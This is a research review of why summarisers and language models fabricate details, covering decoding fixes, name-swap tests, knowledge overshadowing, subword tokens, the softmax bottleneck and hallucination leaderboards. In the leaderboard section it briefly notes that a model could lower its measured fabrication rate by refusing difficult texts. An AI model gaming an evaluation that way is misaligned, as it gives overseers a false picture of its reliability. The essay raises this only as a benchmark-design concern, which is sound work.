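In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) suggest that summarisers fall back on frequent words when they are uncertain. They tested two models trained on XSum, BART and a transformer without pretraining, by computing each model's average entropy at different kinds of word in 500 reference summaries. Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked unsupported passages in these summaries.

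| Words in the reference summary | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 2.39 | 3.81 |
| First word of an unsupported passage | 3.11 | 4.20 |
| Later words of an unsupported passage | 2.45 | 3.74 |

The paper's main text and appendix differ on which model is which, and the main text gives 3.69 instead of 3.81. Either way, entropy was higher at the first unsupported word. In the model with the lower figures, the increase is like going from 11 equally likely words to 22.

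Entropy then fell back to about its usual level for the rest of the passage. This fits "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", where one wrong detail probably made the next easy to predict. A program that checks only for uncertainty would miss most of the words in a long fabrication.

However, journalists wrote these words, and the models only assigned probabilities to them. Even a good model's predictions should be uncertain where the reference adds a detail that the article lacks. The figures show that entropy tends to be higher where a reference departs from the article, but not that a model fabricates more when its entropy is high, or that the words it rates most probable at such points are frequent ones. Van der Poel and colleagues hypothesise that frequency plays a role but do not measure it.

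### Subtracting what the model expected

Their remedy changes how beam search scores words at uncertain steps. A separate language model, trained on XSum text, estimates how likely each word would be without the article. If the summariser's entropy is at or above a threshold $\tau$, the score becomes:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid y, x) - \lambda \log P(w \mid y)$$

Below the threshold, the score is the ordinary log-probability. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the rule penalises expected words.

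This example uses invented numbers, including a threshold of 3.5 and a weight of 0.5. The summariser gives "destabilize" a probability of 0.20 and "thwart" 0.15, and divides the rest equally among 65 other words. The entropy is 3.6, which is above the threshold, so the rule applies.

| Word | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Ordinary score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
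| "destabilize" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −1.61 | 0.35 |
| "thwart" | 0.15 | 0.002 | −1.90 | 1.21 |
| Each other word | 0.01 | 0.001 | −4.61 | −1.15 |

The article makes "thwart" 75 times as likely and "destabilize" only 10 times as likely, so "thwart" now has the higher score. But a large weight can also promote the wrong word just because it is so unexpected. If one of the other words had a probability of only 0.000001 without the article, its adjusted score would be 2.30, higher than that of either verb.

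Van der Poel and colleagues selected weights of 0.13 for the transformer without pretraining and 0.66 for BART, with thresholds of about 3.6. They evaluated the summaries with ROUGE-L and two automatic fact checkers. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

| Measure | Transformer: ordinary | Transformer: adjusted | BART: ordinary | BART: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
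| Checker trained for XSum | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Checker trained on CNN/Daily Mail | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.232 | 0.227 |

The benefit is small at best, because the checkers give conflicting results on whether the summaries became more accurate. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the one trained for XSum, which is reasonable, but they did not have people judge the summaries. Using the adjusted score at every step lowered ROUGE-L by 3.1%, but the threshold, which restricts that score to uncertain steps, limited the drop to 1.0%.

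Their example shows one improvement and one new error. In the article, a drunk driver hit and killed a police support officer on a motorbike. With the new rule, BART changed "a man" to "a drink-driver", which is correct and more specific. The other model, which had described the death of "a man", now wrote that the crash "killed a couple". The article uses "couple" only where the driver admits to drinking "a couple of pints". The rule may have promoted the word because it appears in the article, even though the resulting statement is false.

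Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, instead compare a word's probability given the article with its probability given only the article's topic. They think a topic can trigger typical phrases that override the article's details. See and colleagues suspected a similar cause for the invented U.N. force in Sinai. Chae and colleagues report more faithful summaries on XSum.

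### A name that outweighs the text

A cleaner way to test the decoder's expectations is to change one detail in the article and see whether the summary follows the text. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country. They left the rest of the text unchanged, including the stated nationality, and sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries.

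In one case, the French sprinter Antoine Richard was renamed "Naoki Tsukahara" in the source text, which still called him a former athlete from France and a French champion. BART, trained on XSum, wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

The researchers counted a summary as an error if it gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. They also tested the pretrained models before any summarisation training by having them complete "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country. All figures are percentages, and "American" covers all of the Americas, including Cuba and Brazil.

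| Origin of the new name | BART: errors in summaries | PEGASUS: errors in summaries | BART: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: country guessed from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 27.1 | 4.6 | 71.2 | 44.0 |
| European | 13.1 | 1.4 | 54.5 | 18.5 |
| African | 3.7 | 1.6 | 35.3 | 15.7 |
| American | 2.8 | 0.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |

Both models made this error more often in summaries for countries they could guess more reliably from names. The correlation across countries was about 0.8 for each model. PEGASUS made fewer errors partly because it copied longer passages.

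The models had probably seen these Wikipedia pages in pretraining, so they might have recognised the people. Ladhak and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names from another source. BART still made errors for 26% of Chinese names and 32% of Vietnamese ones, but only 4% of German and 2% of French names. BART seems to have learned what names from a country look like, as well as facts about individuals.

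Training on CNN/Daily Mail instead of XSum greatly reduced the errors, but the correlation across countries rose to 0.91. Noisy references may therefore make a model more likely to depart from the source, while pretraining influences what it writes when it does. Training only a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model, cut BART's overall error rate on XSum from 12.9% to 6.7%, but ROUGE-L also fell, from 36.4 to 35.1.

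When Ladhak and colleagues replaced a French name with a Vietnamese one, 32% of BART's summaries gave the person's nationality as Vietnamese, even though the source still said "French". This is strong evidence that a summariser can override a clear statement in its source, but not that it prefers common words. They did not measure frequency, but "French" is almost certainly more common than "Vietnamese" in English text, so the model replaced a common word with a rarer one. The effect depended on how strongly the name suggested a country. They suggest that Vietnamese or Korean names may point clearly to one country, while Swahili names are found in several.

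The same mechanism could have led See and colleagues' model to describe a rugby player as "dutch", if "francis" or the word before it suggested a European. But their model had no pretraining, and nobody has tested it by swapping names.

### When frequent associations displace rarer ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, varied frequency directly. They call it "knowledge overshadowing" when a frequent association makes a model ignore part of its input. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, for instance, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had outweighed "singer".

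For the main experiment, the researchers trained language models on sequences of random tokens. Each training set contained two kinds of sequence, identical except for a distinguishing part and the answer that followed. One kind was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. They then gave the model the rarer sequence and checked whether it produced the answer that followed the more common one.

They divided the rate of these errors by the rate at which the model recalled the common answer correctly. This relative rate $R$ rose with the ratio $P$ between the two frequencies:

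$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much to the error rate as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because the error rate cannot rise above 100%.

The earlier example of "Tunisia" and "Norway" also suggests a logarithmic relationship, because the evidence for the rarer word had to exceed the logarithm of the frequency ratio. If the strength of the evidence varied evenly across cases, the share that fell short would rise linearly with that logarithm. Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation, based on how well models generalise from frequent patterns, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

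They found similar logarithmic relationships for model size and for the length of the shared text relative to the distinguishing part. One test used Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a cat in a box may be alive or dead. They asked GPT-4o how likely the cat was to be alive if it was dead when placed in the box, and it correctly answered 0%. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, it answered 50%, although the description still said that the cat was dead.

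Zhang and colleagues used the formulas fitted to random tokens to predict errors in models fine-tuned on sentences about invented facts. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true error rate. If the true rate was 50%, a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that frequency itself causes errors, because the researchers varied only frequency. The evidence from ordinary pretraining is much weaker. The researchers asked OLMo, a model with public training data, a few questions and counted related phrases in that data. When asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo listed soccer players and a woman. The training data contained 112,177 mentions matching the more common association and 5,124 matching the rarer one. The paper prints five such examples, which illustrate the problem but cannot establish how often it happens.

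None of this involved summarisation, where the correct word is usually in the input. NQ-Swap is a closer comparison. It pairs questions with passages in which researchers have replaced the answer with another name. The model should give the name in the passage, but a version of Llama 2 did so only 8.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues raised this to 26.8% with a rule much like van der Poel and colleagues'. They remove parts of the input one at a time to find a part whose removal hardly changes the next-word probabilities, which suggests that the model is ignoring it. They then subtract the predictions made without that part. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), uses the same kind of removal to predict errors.

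The removal test would also work on a summariser. If deleting "thwart" from the Nigerian article barely changed the probabilities at the point where the model wrote "destabilize", the model was probably not using the word. A large change would mean that the word did affect the prediction, even though the model still wrote "destabilize".

### When the text contradicts the model's memory

Recent work mostly studies this conflict by asking models questions about a short passage. In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing an answer. The usual method takes the most probable word at each step. The second always subtracts the prediction the model makes without the passage. Their method uses attention weights to predict whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory, and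 subtracts only if they predict a conflict. The figures are percentages of correct answers from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | NQ-Swap (altered passages) | TriviaQA (ordinary questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual choice | 36.5 | 81.4 |
| Always subtract | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| Subtract when a conflict seems likely | 54.2 | 83.9 |

Always subtracting helps when memory is wrong, but does a lot of damage when memory and text agree. The same problem arises in summarisation, since much of what the model predicts from memory is true. The usual method's 36.5% on NQ-Swap is far above the 8.5% in Zhang and colleagues' test of a similar model, so these rates depend heavily on the set-up.

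The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites some studies in which models relied too much on memory when it conflicted with the supplied text, and others in which they mostly followed the text. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that such conflicts lowered performance except in tasks that required no knowledge. Copying a name from an article should require almost no knowledge, but rewording a claim may draw on knowledge of what usually happens.

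Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the role of frequency in 31 models. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Of these, 17 models answered from memory more often for frequently mentioned countries. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. They may have been trained on enough text to remember even rare countries well, or the frequency estimates, which came from a general word list, may not match the models' training data.

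Where the effect exists, it differs from rare-word substitution. Models ignored the text for frequent subjects because their memories of those subjects were stronger. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise says that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on the text when they are less confident. A summariser that behaved this way would be more likely to contradict an article about Barack Obama than one about Aljaz Bedene, because it would have learned little about Bedene.

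The wording of the prompt could matter more than frequency. In Qwen3-14B, changing the question format shifted the share of answers drawn from memory by 95 percentage points. Replacing the one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow the text, typically by 19 points. News articles are coherent and much longer, so one-sentence tests probably exaggerate how often a summariser would rely on memory instead of the source.

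In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had current models summarise English news articles in 24 other languages. One article says that the football club Hibs will play Falkirk in the "Scottish Cup semi finals". The German summary got this right, the Hungarian one called the match the final, and the Turkish one said it was in the semi-final of the "Champions Cup".

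The Turkish error seems to replace a less familiar competition with a more familiar one. The Hungarian error keeps the competition but changes the round, which is harder to explain by familiarity. Ryu and colleagues did not compare how often these terms occur in each language's training text. A mistake in translation could also have produced either error.

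## Did splitting words into smaller pieces solve the rare-word problem?

Almost all current language models generate text from subword tokens, pieces that can be combined to spell any word. The switch to subwords tests the limited-vocabulary explanation. If summarisers made factual errors only because their vocabularies lacked the right words, the errors should have stopped after the switch.

### Building words from pieces

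Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, chose the pieces with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which they adapted from data compression. The program starts with single characters and counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol and repeats the process for a set number of merges.

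Their code includes a toy corpus in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" twice, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. Each word ends with a marker, shown here as a dot. These are the first five merges:

| Pair | Occurrences | New piece |
|---|---|---|
| e + s | 9 | es |
| es + t | 9 | est |
| est + · | 9 | est· |
| l + o | 7 | lo |
| lo + w | 7 | low |

To split a new word, the program breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. "Lowest" is not in the corpus, but it becomes "low" and "est·". The surname "lowenstein" becomes "low" followed by seven single letters and the end marker, a clumsy split that a model can still read and write.

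"Thiem" would still fail here because the toy corpus has no "h" or "m", but real training text contains every ordinary letter. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) uses a version that starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it needs no UNK even for an unfamiliar alphabet.

Sennrich and colleagues used a German training text with 1.75 million different words, but a list of all of them would still have missed 1,079 words in a test set. BPE covered the whole test set with 63,000 word pieces and made the training text only 12% longer.

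Koehn and Knowles give the example of a German-to-English system with a vocabulary of 50,000 that split the surname "Elabdellaoui" into "E", "lab", "d", "ell", "a" and "oui", and reproduced it correctly. But the model has to get all six pieces right. If it gave each one a probability of 0.9, the whole name would have a probability of only 0.53.

### Errors without UNK

BART can spell any name, but Pagnoni and colleagues' annotators still found factual errors in 24% of its CNN/Daily Mail summaries. It also described people with Vietnamese names as Vietnamese when they were French in the source text, although it had the pieces to write "French". A limited vocabulary explains why See and colleagues' baseline could not write "thiem", but it cannot explain BART's errors.

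The comparison doesn't show how many errors the switch prevented, because BART also differs from the baseline in its design and pretraining. Fabrication has continued, and Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur still treat it as an open problem in *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026). They trace it to the training data, the training process and the way models generate text.

Building words from pieces also introduced a new kind of error, the invented word. Sennrich and colleagues compared their systems with one that copied a word from the source when it had no translation for it. Of the German words in the reference translations that never occurred in training, the copying system produced 26.5% and the best BPE system produced 29.8%. But when the copying system wrote a word that never occurred in training, it was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the BPE system.

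A BPE system translating into Russian turned "rakfisk", a Norwegian fish dish, into the Cyrillic equivalent of "prafisk". Sennrich and colleagues trace this to training pairs in which BPE had split the same word differently in the two languages, so the system learned to translate "rak" as "pra". A summariser should make this mistake less often, since it splits the article and the summary by the same rules.

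### Rare words became easier, but not easy

Splitting can also help with rare words that are already on the list. Sennrich and colleagues compared two systems that differed only in how many German words they kept whole. One kept the 50,000 most common words, and the other kept 500,000. Both spelled the remaining words from pairs of letters.

The words between those two cut-offs appeared 2 to about 60 times in training. The system that kept them whole did much worse as they became rarer, then recovered once words were rare enough that it spelled them out. The other system's accuracy was more stable. So a model can be bad at a rare word because it has to learn that word as a single unit, and splitting it into pieces that also occur in other words reduces the problem.

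Koehn and Knowles tested how rare words are translated by comparing their neural system with an older phrase-based one, which builds translations from a table of stored phrases. The two had the same BLEU score and almost the same accuracy on individual words.

| German source words | Neural system with BPE | Phrase-based system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Seen once in training | 52.2% | 48.6% |
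| Never seen in training | 60.1% | 53.2% |

The neural system did better than the other system on the rarest words, contrary to its reputation at the time, but its accuracy on them was 10 to 18 points below its average. Oddly, both systems did better on unseen words than on words they had seen once. The mix of words may partly explain this. Of the first 100 unseen words, 12 were numbers, which are usually easy to carry over, compared with 4 of the first 100 words seen once.

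Verbs and adjectives were harder than nouns at most frequencies. One sentence used the verb "einkesselte", which neither system had seen, to say that the police had surrounded a man. The phrase-based system left the verb in German. The neural system processed it as "ein", "kes", "sel" and "te", and wrote that police "stabbed him". As with "destabilize", the sentence is fluent but the verb is wrong, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it. The system could have written any English verb, so its vocabulary cannot have caused the error.

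Kumar and Tsvetkov included a BPE system in their French-to-English comparison, scored in the same way as the two systems described earlier.

| Occurrences in training | Whole words | BPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 5–9 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 10–99 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 100–999 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) helped with most of the rare words and made no real difference to the others. Even so, its score for words seen two to nine times was at most half its score for the most common words. It translated the French "saboter" as the non-word "sabottate", while the system that predicted embeddings produced "sabotage".

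### Tokens that training almost missed

Subword vocabularies also contain rare tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from a smaller sample of text than they use to train the model. A string that is common in the sample but almost absent from the training text gets a token that rarely appears in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) call such tokens under-trained. They traced several in StarCoder2, a model for programming code, to a single document that repeats a very long made-up name to show how long Java variables can be.

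Merging also leaves fragments behind. In the toy corpus, every "es" has become part of "est·", so "es" is still on the list but no longer occurs on its own in the text. Chizhov and colleagues found fragments such as "perty" and "verride" among the under-trained tokens of a model they trained on code.

Land and Bartolo look for these tokens in the model's weights. An unused token is never the correct answer, so training only ever pushes its row in the output layer away from the decoder's vectors, as in Yu and colleagues' analysis. The rows of all such tokens therefore end up pointing in a similar direction. If $u$ is the average row of some tokens known to be unused, the distance of token $i$ from them is:

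$$d_i = 1 - \frac{W_i \cdot u}{\lVert W_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A distance near zero suggests that a token is under-trained. For models with separate input embeddings, they look for unusually short embeddings instead, because many training programs gradually shrink the embeddings of tokens that don't appear in the text. They then ask the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% with every prompt.

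| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 49 | 0.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

OpenAI's models before GPT-4o also failed on many of these tokens. They sometimes output something else in place of the token and then failed to distinguish it from the original.

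The problem has not gone away. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 16,884 of 248,320 tokens (6.8%), and Gemma-4-31B on 21,740 of 262,144 (8.3%). Llama 3.1 8B failed on 11,733, about 21 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The *GlitchPatch* test is much stricter because it covers the whole vocabulary and requires an exact match, so the higher counts do not mean that the problem has grown.

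Tang and colleagues also replaced each failing token with well-trained pieces that spell the same string, without changing the text or the model. This repaired 82% of the tokens that had failed the repetition test. In a separate test on five models, accuracy at copying text that contained problem tokens rose from 39.5% to 65.7%.

This is strong evidence that the token itself caused many of the failures, since the string was the same in both conditions. The choice of pieces also mattered. On three models, splitting each token by a fixed rule repaired at most 54% of the tokens that failed at least one of the three tests (repeating, spelling and counting characters), while choosing the pieces by trial repaired 85% to 89%.

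### How close is this to losing "thwart"?

Under-trained tokens are the closest parallel in later models to the loss of a rare listed word. In both cases the correct item is in the input and on the output list, but it was rarely or never the right answer during training. In both cases the model can also produce a plausible falsehood. Given "fortawesome" as a single under-trained token, one model described a fort-building game. When a space split the name into two ordinary words, the model correctly described an icon library.

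However, most under-trained tokens are far rarer than "thwart" is likely to have been. Land and Bartolo ran their repetition test on 49,575 tokens of OLMo, whose training data is public. Only 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the most suspicious 2%. Of the other 48,582 tokens, 16 failed, so a token that was merely uncommon almost always passed. But the pass mark was low enough that a token with a probability of 5% would pass, even if the model would normally write something else.

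The model may also fail to recognise an under-trained token in its input, because the token's input embedding has had no training either. This is unlikely to have happened with "thwart", because See and colleagues' baseline generated the word correctly in its next sentence.

Many of these tokens would not appear in news articles anyway. Chizhov and colleagues classified the most suspicious 2% of tokens in three code models. In StarCoder2, 44% were variable and function names or parts of them, and in Qwen2.5 Coder, 93% were words or characters from non-Latin scripts. Repeating a string on request is also easier than summarising, where the model must determine that the word is needed.

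### When one vector cannot favour the right words

Splitting words into smaller pieces changed the vocabulary, but not how the output layer scores each token. The layer still compares a single vector $z$ with one fixed row of weights per token. Chang and McCallum (2022) show in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* that this can make some combinations of probabilities impossible, however common the words are.

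Their example is a jester who debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first, and "decided on the" one or the other. "King" and "woman" should be the two most probable next words. But the difference between "king" and "queen" is much like the difference between "man" and "woman", so the four rows roughly form a parallelogram. If they form an exact one, then for any $z$:

$$W_{\text{king}} \cdot z + W_{\text{woman}} \cdot z = W_{\text{queen}} \cdot z + W_{\text{man}} \cdot z$$

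Suppose "king" and "woman" both score 5. "Queen" and "man" must then add up to 10, so at least one of them scores 5 or more. No choice of $z$ puts both correct words ahead of both wrong ones. A larger vector doesn't help as long as the equation holds. In practice the equation holds only approximately, so the right ranking may be possible but hard to learn.

Because of this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, a model can rank a word that the text never mentions above one that it does. Chang and McCallum trained GPT-2 on sentences with two possible endings, then tested it on one that said "I went to Paris and Germany before" and had to end with the writer's favourite of the two. The model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.893, "France" 0.045 and "Germany" 0.033. A version that could use several vectors at once assigned "Paris" 0.544, "Germany" 0.389 and "France" 0.064.

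None of these words is rare, so the bottleneck is a separate cause of error from low frequency, but the two can combine. If a rare word's row lies exactly halfway between the rows of two common words, its score is always the average of theirs, so it can never be higher than both. Chang and McCallum cite an earlier finding that frequent words can keep rare ones from scoring highest in this way, and treat it as a special case of their own result.

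It is less clear that the bottleneck could produce "destabilize". The bottleneck matters most when several dissimilar words are plausible, but only one verb or a close synonym fits the sentence about thwarting criminals. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on that kind of error.

### Do pretrained summarisers still need a pointer?

A pointer can avoid the bottleneck because it scores words from the article separately. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, added several such output layers to T5 and BART, pretrained models that normally have no copy mechanism. In the simplest version, the model produces one vector to score words that occur in the article and another to score all other words. If "king" and "woman" occur in the article but "queen" and "man" do not, the equation no longer ties their scores together.

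Their full version also scores words with the encoder's vectors, as a pointer does, and uses another vector for the 20 most probable remaining words. They measured accuracy with FactCC, an automatic checker that gives scores from 0 to 1.

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail: ordinary | CNN/Daily Mail: new layer | XSum: ordinary | XSum: new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 0.462 | 0.481 | 0.254 | 0.273 |
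| T5-Base | 0.478 | 0.487 | 0.249 | 0.260 |
| BART-Base | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.241 | 0.242 |
| BART-Large | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.263 | 0.248 |

The new layer raised the score in seven of the eight comparisons, but the largest gain was about two points out of 100. T5-Base gained about half as much as T5-Small. The two BART models gained half a point or less on CNN/Daily Mail, and BART-Large scored lower on XSum. Chang and colleagues suggest that smaller models benefit more because wrong words are more likely to lie between the right ones when the vectors have fewer dimensions.

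Most of the gain did not require a pointer. T5-Small scored 0.477 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.272 on XSum when the article's words were given their own vector, compared with 0.482 and 0.274 with CopyNet, one of the original copy mechanisms. Chang and colleagues conclude that pointers help pretrained models mainly by getting around the bottleneck, and much less by using attention to find the right word, which the scores support for T5-Small.

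They also report that their methods usually copy more words from the input, and Ladhak and colleagues found that more copying can by itself raise a faithfulness score. Nobody checked these summaries by hand, so a two-point gain on an automatic checker is weak evidence that they contain fewer false statements.

Chang and colleagues could not add the new layers to a larger model, but they tried the jester's sentence on GPT-3.5. The model gave "queen", the wrong word, only a small probability. It still gave "woman" about 67%, although the sentence gives no reason to prefer the woman to the king.

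## How often do current language models fabricate in summaries?

In August 2025, the top models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1%. Three months later, Vectara switched to a new set of articles because the old ones were no longer hard enough to distinguish the best models. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% on the new set.

Vectara sells software that detects and corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem persists. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering readers two of these products. Vectara also ranks its own models, one of which was among the top models in August with a hallucination rate of 0.9%.

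### One summary per article

The leaderboard gives every model the same articles and instructions. The model must write a concise summary, keep to a fifth of the original length and use only the information in the passage, without inference or outside knowledge. The test therefore measures faithfulness, and even a true addition, like the "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith, would break the rules.

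A detector called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the percentage of such summaries.

Refusing to summarise an article does not count against a model, so a model could lower its fabrication rate by refusing difficult texts. Vectara therefore publishes each model's answer rate, and its chart of the best 25 models excludes any that answered less than 95% of the time. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also stops outsiders from checking individual verdicts.

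### Why did the rates rise?

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the old test set, whose articles came from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to base its answer on.) Half the articles had about 217 words or fewer, and a quarter had no more than 42, which leaves little to summarise.

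The new set has over 7,700 texts instead of 1,000, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. The texts cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex and gives the example of a passage from a chip's reference manual about which pins control how the device starts up.

On this set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These figures date from November 2025. The main developers have released newer models since, so the figures are a poor guide to rates in late 2026.

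Vectara attributes the increase to the longer and harder articles. Its breakdown supports this, because rates were higher for complex texts than for simple ones and generally rose with length. But Vectara changed the instructions to the models at the same time, and switched its detector from a publicly downloadable version of HHEM to a commercial one. The published figures do not separate the effects of these changes.

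Longer articles would raise the share of summaries containing an error even if the error rate per sentence stayed the same, because their summaries are longer. The limit of a fifth of the article's length allows about 43 words for a 217-word article and 2,000 words for a 10,000-word one. A rate per sentence would show how much of the increase comes from length.

### How well do the detectors agree with people?

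Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, checked several detectors against human judgements, including those in FaithBench. FaithBench contains 75 articles from the old leaderboard, each summarised by ten models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Human annotators labelled hallucinations "unwanted" if they contradicted the article or had no support, "benign" if they were absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" if they were unclear.

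By majority vote, 396 of the 750 summaries (53%) had an unwanted hallucination, and only 203 (27%) had no hallucination of any kind. These rates are not typical, because the researchers picked articles where automatic detectors disagreed about the summaries.

The measure of agreement is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries that a detector catches and the share of good ones that it passes. The downloadable HHEM scored 52.6% on FaithBench, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. FaithBench is a harsh test for HHEM because its articles were selected using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. On three other collections, HHEM scored between 64% and 77%. Tamber and colleagues did not test the commercial version that now produces the leaderboard's rates.

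They then built a better judge, FaithJudge, which prompts a language model to assess a summary after showing it other summaries of the same article with the annotators' marks. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench this way, compared with at most 68.8% without the examples. However, the method requires people to annotate several summaries of every article first.

| Annotators' label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
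|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| No hallucination | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The 84.0% figure excludes the two middle groups. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as errors too, on the 72 articles they use for a leaderboard, the figure fell to 77.6%. The annotators often disagreed with each other about the middle groups, so no detector could agree with all of them.

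FaithJudge missed 74 unwanted hallucinations and raised 27 false alarms, so it undercounted hallucinations overall. When hallucinations are rarer, the same accuracy can produce an overcount. If it were equally accurate on 1,000 easier summaries, of which 100 were bad, it would catch 81 of the bad ones and wrongly flag about 120 of the 900 good ones, giving a rate of 20% instead of 10%. A detector with this accuracy can't measure low rates without a correction for false alarms.

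### The same summaries under different judges

Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to rank models from the first half of 2025 and earlier. The table gives the share of summaries with hallucinations for eight of these models, counting unusable answers as errors. RAGTruth is another human-annotated collection, and the researchers had removed the articles from it that earlier models summarised without trouble.

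| Model | 72 FaithBench articles | 150 RAGTruth articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 38% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 13% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model here, did about as well as GPT-4.5 on the RAGTruth articles. With 150 summaries per model, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two columns is much larger than most differences between models, so the choice of articles again matters more than the choice of model.

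The measured hallucination rate also depends on which model is the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three language models judge the same 511 o3-mini responses, which included answers to questions and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash found hallucinations in 29 of them (6%), o3-mini in 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18%). The three judges ranked the models they compared in nearly the same order, and o3-mini did not rank itself first, so this method's rankings seem more reliable than its rates.

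HHEM's rankings are less reassuring. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, Vectara's old HHEM-based leaderboard ordered 16 differently from FaithBench's annotators, while FaithJudge ordered six differently. Random ordering would reverse about 22. Some of the leaderboard's 16 disagreements may come from its wider selection of articles rather than HHEM's mistakes.

The two methods also give different impressions of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Vectara points out that several of them had rates above 10% on its new articles, and that Gemini 3 Pro missed the top 25. But FaithJudge ranked two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, first and fourth out of 12. Such models may draw more inferences, which Vectara's instructions forbid, but neither source tests this.

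### Which errors are easiest to recognise?

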